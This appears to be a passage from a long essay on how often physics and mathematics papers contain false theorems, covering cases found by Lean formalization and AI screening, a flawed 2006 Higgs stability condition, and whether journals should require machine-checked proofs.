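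Most physics papers rely on approximations, simulations or data, and they go wrong in other ways, such as when an author uses an approximation outside its range or a program has a bug. A mistake about "for every" and "there is" in one theorem is almost no evidence of how often these errors happen. Krippendorf and colleagues also point out that physicists rarely write their results as definitions and theorems, so the hardest part of formalization is often working out what to formalize. Many papers can't be checked until someone decides exactly what their claims are.

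Failures are also much better publicized than successes. Tooby-Smith's refutation became a paper and a *New Scientist* story, whereas a paper that passes usually just adds a few files to a library. If the true error rate is 1% and different people formalize 50 papers, there is about a 40% chance that at least one fails, and people will mostly hear about that one.

Successful proof checks do attract attention if the theorem is famous enough. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers it was based on. Some of the Lean results were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions, but none of the differences he investigated came from an error in the literature.

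### Slips, gaps and false theorems

Mathematicians have formalized far more than physicists have, so their experience is the best available comparison. Lawrence Paulson, Manuel Eberl and colleagues discussed errors that formalization had uncovered on the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle. Eberl thought it "at most a slight exaggeration" to say that formalizing any non-trivial proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases. Most are easy to fix, and nobody publishes them. When he writes to authors about more serious ones, he gets a reply about half the time.

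By that standard nearly every paper contains an error, so the answer depends on which errors count. It helps to separate three kinds:

- **Slip:** the printed statement is wrong, but a reader who knows the field can tell what the author meant, and that is true.
- **Repairable gap:** the proof fails, but the theorem survives with a better argument.
- **False theorem:** the claim that the author intended is untrue.

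The best figures on slips come from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months, they wrote the main theorems of 50 recent papers from the *Annals*, a leading mathematics journal, in Lean, without the proofs. They then had AI systems compare each statement with the paper. In seven papers, a missing assumption made the printed theorem false. Human reviewers had already found slips in two other papers.

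Seven in 50 is 14%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 27%. The group mostly chose theorems that were easy to state in Lean, so this is not a random sample either. Nearly all the missing assumptions were trivial. Manjul Bhargava's theorem on random polynomials is false for n = 2 and requires n ≥ 3. An inequality of Larry Guth and James Maynard can fail at T = 1. A theorem by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao requires a certain set to be nonempty.

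The 2006 Higgs theorem also fails only in borderline cases, but its error is more than a slip. Maniatis and colleagues named the marginal case and stated a separate, incorrect rule for it, whereas nobody needs the Guth–Maynard inequality at T = 1.

By 2 October, Lean users had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the same project's 50 statements, so at most ten of the corrected theorems can be false. The true number is probably much smaller, because a theorem can lack a Lean proof only because the proof is long. A Lean proof does not show that the published proof is correct, since it may use a different argument.

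Several well-known cases are repairable gaps. In October 2023 Tao was formalizing his own paper on an inequality between averages of products when he found that a bound in the proof contained

½·log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)),

which is infinite for n = 3 and k = 2. The problem affected only small values of n, so he treated those separately and adjusted some constants. A year later, Antoine Chambert-Loir came across an error in a 60-year-old proof while working on material for the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof was part of the theory of divided powers, which gives a meaning to expressions like xⁿ/n! in settings where division by n! is impossible. Mathematicians quickly repaired it, according to the summary that Wheeler (2024) quotes in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*.

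Other gaps take more work to fix. Eberl mentions one that could be fixed only by proving a stronger theorem with a much more complicated argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized a paper from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and found a counterexample to one of its lemmas. The published proof does not work as written, but the theorem that depends on the lemma may still be true.

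### False stability conditions in Higgs physics

Physicists had found false theorems about Higgs potentials before, without a proof assistant. In 2020 Igor Ivanov and Francisco Vazão showed that published stability conditions for certain symmetric models with three doublets were necessary but not sufficient. A potential could satisfy those conditions and still have no lower bound, as in the 2006 paper.

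Such conditions may be unusually easy to get wrong, because they have to cover every direction in a many-dimensional space and every choice of parameters. If so, the failure of the 2006 theorem is better evidence about this one subject than about physics as a whole. Tooby-Smith also draws a narrower lesson, warning after discussions with Ivanov that checking a potential along rays is not always enough, particularly in the marginal case.

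Errors also spread from paper to paper. Maniatis and Nachtmann used the faulty condition again for three doublets and then for any number, so one mistake led to false claims in three papers. Similarly, Xena reports that OpenAI retracted three of the 722 AI-written mathematics papers it released in October because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count another 14 proofs from the release that needed repairs within days. Shared errors make small samples even less informative, since papers by the same authors or on the same method are likely to be right or wrong together.

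### What AI screening has found

AI systems can now check far more papers than people can, and several projects have published error rates. The rates differ widely, mainly because the projects count different things.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published papers on AI. About 54% of them, or roughly two and a half per paper, are in mathematics or formulas. The rest are in the text, tables, figures or cross-references. The count includes many minor mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how many main results are false.

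In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used AI to look for errors in tens of thousands of mathematics papers and reported error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview. These figures are hard to trust because the paper is inconsistent. It gives the total number of papers as "over 37,000" in one place and "over 65,000" in another, while the numbers in its table add up to 48,996. It also gives the error rate in category theory as both 0% and 6.1%. The AI system made mistakes too. It flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and the verdict on four of them was that both Euler and the AI model were wrong.

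Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes a much smaller but more careful check in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in the proof of a theorem in a paper he co-wrote. If "a few dozen" means between 30 and 60, the rate is 8% to 17%, though the AI may have missed some mistakes. This rate again covers errors of all kinds.

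The largest project, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, appeared in early December 2026. It is a collection of AI-written Lean translations of papers in mathematics and computer science. An outside count found 27,939 papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), reports that 1,109 of the records, about 4%, carry the label "refuted key results".

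The label means that the AI disproved a statement it had written, which may not be the statement in the paper. Google DeepMind warns that people still need to check that the translations are faithful. Mistranslation is common even in careful work. In the *Annals* project, the AI audit found mistakes in the group's own Lean code for 11 papers and missing assumptions in seven papers. Browning and colleagues note that *Formal Conjectures*, an earlier DeepMind collection of 3,604 statements, has needed 511 corrections of this kind. The true share of false key results in *Formal Papers* could therefore be well below 4%. It could also be higher, because the AI may have missed errors or unknowingly corrected them while translating.

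One flagged paper, on Bayesian learning, shows how hard the cases can be to classify. Several of its theorems assume that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits, reaches its lowest value. The AI's counterexample is a function that approaches zero but never reaches it, like the marginal Higgs potential that has a lower bound but no state of lowest energy. The AI added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. Whether this was a slip or a false theorem depends on whether the authors had taken the condition for granted, and nobody had contacted them.

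### Physics errors found since March 2026

No other physics theorem is known to have failed in a comparable way. Krippendorf and colleagues wrote in October that formalization "has already begun to find some errors", and gave the two-Higgs-doublet potential as their example. One of the three authors is Tooby-Smith, who would probably have known of any other clear case.

The closest later example is a 2026 paper on quantum computing in *Formal Papers*. 新智元 reports that the AI found four possible discrepancies in the paper's statements and in how its algorithm is set up. The AI also proposed corrected versions with proofs. The corrections leave the algorithm and its running time unchanged, so the discrepancies are at most slips.

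Seven months without a second false theorem is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Most of the physics that people formalized in that time was new or standard textbook material, and few people were working through old research papers one by one.

This evidence is compatible with false main theorems in a few per cent of mathematically written physics papers, or in well under 1%. Rates of half or more, near the top of the intervals, are hard to reconcile with mathematicians' experience unless physicists are much less careful. They may be somewhat less careful, since few of them write full proofs, but nobody has measured the difference.

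### How to measure the rate

To study this, researchers would first have to take a random sample of physics papers and record how many make a general claim that Lean can express, such as "this condition is necessary and sufficient". That share would show how much of physics the extrapolation can apply to.

For each suitable paper, two people would independently write the main claim in Lean before anyone tried to prove it. They would compare their versions and ask the paper's authors what they had meant. Otherwise the researchers might count their own mistranslations as errors in the paper, or silently correct real errors. They would then look for a proof or a counterexample, sort any errors into slips, gaps and false theorems, and publish every result. They would put papers they could not finish in a separate category. Leaving them out would bias the result, because a paper whose main claim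 is false, and so cannot be proved, is more likely to go unfinished.

Researchers would need a sample of around 460 papers to measure an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. Even if 100 papers all passed, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

AI screening could reduce the work if the researchers also checked some of the papers it passed. Suppose an AI system flags 100 of 2,000 papers, and 30 of those contain a false theorem. The researchers then fully formalize 200 of the other 1,900, chosen at random, and find two more. That suggests the system missed about 19 errors, which makes 49 in total, a rate of about 2.5%. Because the estimate of missed errors rests on only two cases, the plausible range is about 1.6% to 4.9%. Counting all the flagged papers as errors would have given 5%, and counting only the 30 confirmed ones would have given 1.5%.

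The number of errors found depends heavily on which AI system does the checking. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers to test how many each system would find. The best system found 75.6% of the mathematical errors, but two systems built for reviewing machine-learning papers found at most 2.3% of all the errors. A study using either of those two would have concluded that the literature was almost free of mistakes. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead collects mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition, and tests whether AI can find the flaw in the earlier version. Physicists could build a similar collection that includes the 2006 Higgs paper.

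The checking would take considerable but not prohibitive time. Ilin spent about 50 hours supervising the AI that formalized his plasma theorem. At that rate, it would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work, to get through the 300 papers that people would have to check in the example above. Many of the flagged papers would take less time, because a person can often check a counterexample by hand.

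## Should physics journals ask for machine-checked proofs?

Tooby-Smith sees the failure of the 2006 theorem as a strong reason to make formal verification "the gold standard for physics papers". He does not say what this would mean in practice, including whether journals should reject theoretical papers submitted without Lean code.

Tooby-Smith made his fuller case in *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics*, which appeared in October 2025, before he found the error. The paper argues for a shared library rather than a rule at journals. It compares proof assistants with earlier tools that changed how physicists work. The printing press led to journals, and journals led to peer review. Later, typesetting software and online preprints let physicists distribute new work worldwide overnight. He thinks physicists can use Lean in their own research to check their results, find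 out which assumptions a result really needs, and search for theorems by mathematical structure as well as by keyword.

Krippendorf and colleagues, who include Tooby-Smith, expect that papers in the more mathematical areas of physics will one day come with formal code, and that running it will become a "common first check" on submitted work. They present this as part of a long-term vision.

Physicists outside the small group that builds these tools have said little in public about the idea, so most of the objections come from people who favour formalization. Tooby-Smith started Physlib, and one of his two co-authors on the October article works for Axiomatic AI, which develops formalization tools. Peter Woit's criticism of the free-field project was about what is worth formalizing, not refereeing. *Towards a formally verified framework for quantum physics*, an abstract for a 2026 American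 Physical Society meeting, mentions scepticism about using proof assistants in a subject with a reputation for being intuitive, but it aims to answer that scepticism.

### What referees and proof checkers can each do

A referee judges whether a result is important, new and physically sensible. For the 2006 paper, that meant asking whether physicists needed a general test of stability, whether someone had already published one, and whether a lower bound on the classical potential is relevant to the quantum theory. Lean cannot check any of these things, so it would accept an equally rigorous proof about a potential that nobody has a reason to study.

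Lean requires a proof of every step, including steps no referee would think to question. Maniatis and colleagues justified condition C in half a sentence. Checking one direction at a time gives the right answer for potentials that are stable in the strong or weak sense, so an expert reader could easily have filled in the rest from experience, which was misleading in this case. The journal's referees missed the error, and so, apparently, did everyone who used the paper over the next twenty years.

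### The cost in time and skill

Krippendorf and colleagues accept that formalization used to take too much work for most physicists. A step that takes one line on paper could take a day to write in Lean, and that was hard to justify when an expert's reading seemed sufficient.

People disagreed about whether to ask for machine-checked proofs in mathematical papers even before the latest AI systems. Bernstein's *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) presents case studies to support the hypothesis that authors can often include checked proofs in a paper with theorems with reasonable effort.

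In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes how quickly the effort of formalization has fallen since then. He took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and recalls that he was probably the worst student, but about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check later that an AI system had formalized his papers correctly. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested using AI to formalize their own work, and within a month they had two joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same. Taylor says the process was difficult at first and the code was very poor, but both have improved dramatically.

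Taylor's experience may not carry over to physics. His papers already consisted of definitions and theorems, whereas a physicist may first have to work out what the theorem is.

Requiring checks for every suitable paper could still take a lot of work. Suppose each check takes 50 hours, the time Ilin spent supervising the AI that formalized his plasma theorem. If one paper in 50 has a false main theorem, finding each false theorem would take an average of 2,500 hours. If the rate is one in 200, it would take 10,000 hours. Nobody knows the true rate, and some of the errors would be as harmless as this one.

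Reviewers would have more work too, because they would have to read AI-written code that the authors may not have read themselves. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest having AI agents compare definitions with reference books and look for unsound assumptions before an expert reads the code.

### Results that are not theorems

A rule about proofs would not apply to most of theoretical physics. Douglas writes that physicists trust most of their results without a rigorous proof, because the arguments are coherent, independent calculations agree, and the results account for experiments. He considers some of these results as certain as anything in science.

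Douglas's named hypotheses for the Seiberg–Witten solution let Lean check part of such an argument, and when he tried to verify one of them, he found a loose statement in the physics. Textbooks say that a symmetry of order 2N acts on the set of possible vacua, meaning that it takes 2N applications to bring everything back to the start. In the simplest case, N is 2 and the symmetry multiplies a field φ by i, so it takes four applications to restore φ. But the coordinate that labels the vacua is proportional to φ², which changes sign with each application, so the symmetry acts on the vacua with order two, not four.

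Krippendorf and colleagues concede that Lean seems less suitable for fields that rely mainly on fits to data, but they think having to state error bounds would be a useful habit even there.

Even a clear theorem may depend on mathematics that nobody has put into Lean. Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, using only the paper. Soon afterwards, the company's Poiroux told Scientific American that many areas still lack the building blocks. A journal that required complete machine-checked proofs would therefore favour subjects with good libraries, whatever the quality of the physics.

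Douglas shows a way around this too. For the simplest Seiberg–Witten case, he assumes five classical textbook theorems as axioms, which Lean can list by name. A referee can accept a well-known theorem much more easily than an unexplained gap. The 2006 paper would not have needed such axioms, since Mathlib now covers the mathematics behind condition C.

### Trusting the label too much

A journal that marked papers as "verified" might lead readers to think Lean had checked more than it had. Krippendorf and colleagues say that code that compiles makes its authors overconfident, and they forget to ask whether the definitions mean what they should. Krippendorf and colleagues also fear that formalization would give a "false certificate of value" in a subject that does not suit formal methods, such as history.

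One warning sign they describe is a theorem that sounds like a law of physics but follows immediately from a definition. For example, an author could define a "stable potential" as a potential together with a lower bound, then prove a theorem called `potential_is_stable`. The theorem is true, but it does not show that any particular potential is stable.

An assumption can also fail to restrict anything. An early version of Douglas's code included a hypothesis meant to limit the quantum corrections to the theory. It required that certain coefficients exist, but a single coefficient could absorb any difference between the formula and the theory, so the hypothesis excluded nothing. For each "there is" in a hypothesis, Douglas now asks what prevents someone from choosing the object to fit the answer.

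A journal can reduce this risk by making the important part of the code short and easy to find. In *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao announces a registry of mathematics verified in Lean and explains that readers who are not Lean experts struggle to tell what a collection of code proves. Palomar's template for contributors puts the statement in a small file of its own, where a person can read it and the comparator tool can check the proof against it.

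### Whether physics catches its own errors

Some physicists may think machine-checked proofs are unnecessary because experiments and independent calculations expose any mistake that matters. Douglas does not draw that conclusion, but his example shows why others might. Physicists have three independent ways to calculate the central function of the Seiberg–Witten solution, and all three give the same result. A mistake in one of them would probably have made the results differ.

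The 2006 error is a good test of this view. No experiment could have exposed it, because nobody has found a second Higgs doublet. Even if someone had, no measurement could be precise enough to show that a potential lies exactly on the boundary where the theorem fails.

Independent calculations catch common failures much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a tenth of the potentials the theorem accepted had been unstable. A physicist who picked 30 of the accepted potentials at random and searched numerically for their lowest values would have had about a 96% chance of including an unstable one. For the real theorem, even a huge random sample has essentially no chance of including a counterexample.

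Citations did not help either, and two of the original four physicists repeated the mistake in later papers.

The error was therefore harmless, and lasted so long, because it concerns cases that physicists hardly ever encounter. In practical terms, this supports the relaxed view. But physicists could say that the error was harmless only after Tooby-Smith had found it and others had worked out what depended on it. A similar mistake in a theorem about the special cases that symmetries pick out could do more damage.

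Douglas reports a similar failure of numerical testing in his own project. A proposed set of mathematical axioms passed 62 numerical checks at 40-digit precision, but an AI model he used as a hostile reviewer then found three gaps in the statements, none of which such checks could reveal.

The case for machine checking is therefore strongest for claims about every member of a class, such as "this condition is necessary and sufficient" or "no model of this kind can work". Krippendorf and colleagues make the same point about the search for new theories, where examples alone cannot show that a list of possibilities is complete.

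### What journals ask for now

Mathematics journals offer two models. The first is that of Annals of Mathematics, which asks in its *Submission Guidelines* for a PDF and a declaration of any AI use, but not for a formal proof. Authors should describe any idea or proof that an AI tool contributed and say where it appears in the paper. Authors must be human and take full responsibility for correctness.

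The second is a specialist journal, Annals of Formalized Mathematics. According to its *Aims and scope*, the journal expects papers to come with formal proofs, and it expects authors to link each statement in the text to its formal version and explain possible mismatches. It calls checking this correspondence "inherently human". A physics journal could adopt this practice for papers that include Lean code, without requiring code from everyone else.

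Learned societies have so far mostly discussed the wider problem. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, published in June 2026, which names unreliable results as one of five risks, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In July, Tao opened a meeting in Washington on how to organize mathematical knowledge. Its agenda, the National Academies' *Organizing Mathematical Knowledge in the Age of AI and Formalization* (2026), includes a talk on formally verified knowledge as infrastructure for science and technology. The meeting was for discussion and did not set rules for journals.

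### Checking less than a whole paper

A journal could start by inviting authors to submit a formal statement of their main claim, with or without a proof. For the 2006 paper, with Physlib's definitions, the central claim would be:

```lean
theorem stable_iff_conditionC (P : PotentialParameters) :
    PotentialIsStable P ↔
      ∀ k : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3), ‖k‖ ^ 2 ≤ 1 →
        0 < quarticTermReduced P k ∨
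        (quarticTermReduced P k = 0 ∧
          0 ≤ massTermReduced P k) := by sorry
```

Even without a proof, this statement removes the ambiguity in "all possible directions". A referee or an AI prover could then look for a proof or a counterexample.

Checking this one lemma would have been enough to find the error. Nobody would have needed to formalize the formulas for f and g, the set I or the Higgs masses. If nobody managed to prove the lemma, the journal could ask the authors for a better argument or have them present the marginal case as a conjecture. Rejecting the paper would be too harsh, since the claim might still be true.

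Authors can also check their drafts before a referee sees them, as Taylor does. He writes that a long paper on differential equations typically has five or six largely independent parts that must fit together at the end. He and his collaborators use machine-checked parts as "checkpoints", which let them take bigger risks in the rest of the work. When Taylor only wants to know quickly whether a theorem is correct, he lets AI write the Lean code with little guidance. To explore the structure of a proof or a whole field, he guides the definitions and statements himself. He thinks human-led formalization to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem. He has published instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

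In 2006, with today's tools, Maniatis and colleagues could have proved in Lean that their original condition, with J2 > 0, guarantees a lower bound. When they revised their first version and changed `<` to `≤`, the proof would have stopped compiling, and they would have known before adding Theorem 1 that the new condition needed a closer look.

Tooby-Smith prefers review inside a shared library, where experts judge the physics and later contributors improve the code. A journal article, by contrast, stays as it is unless the publisher corrects it. He recognizes that this difference can cause trouble. For example, if Alice improves code that Bob is writing a paper about, Bob has to decide whether to describe her version and whether to make her an author. Tooby-Smith also notes that many physicists are used to working in small groups, often in secret.

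One of the founders of the journal *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* says in a CNRS article of the same name that submissions often describe contributions to collaborative projects, which makes it hard to identify the code that belongs to a paper. Krippendorf and colleagues propose giving each Physlib release a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals use for articles, and listing all contributors as authors. A physicist could then cite the exact version of the code behind a theorem, even if other people later changed the code.
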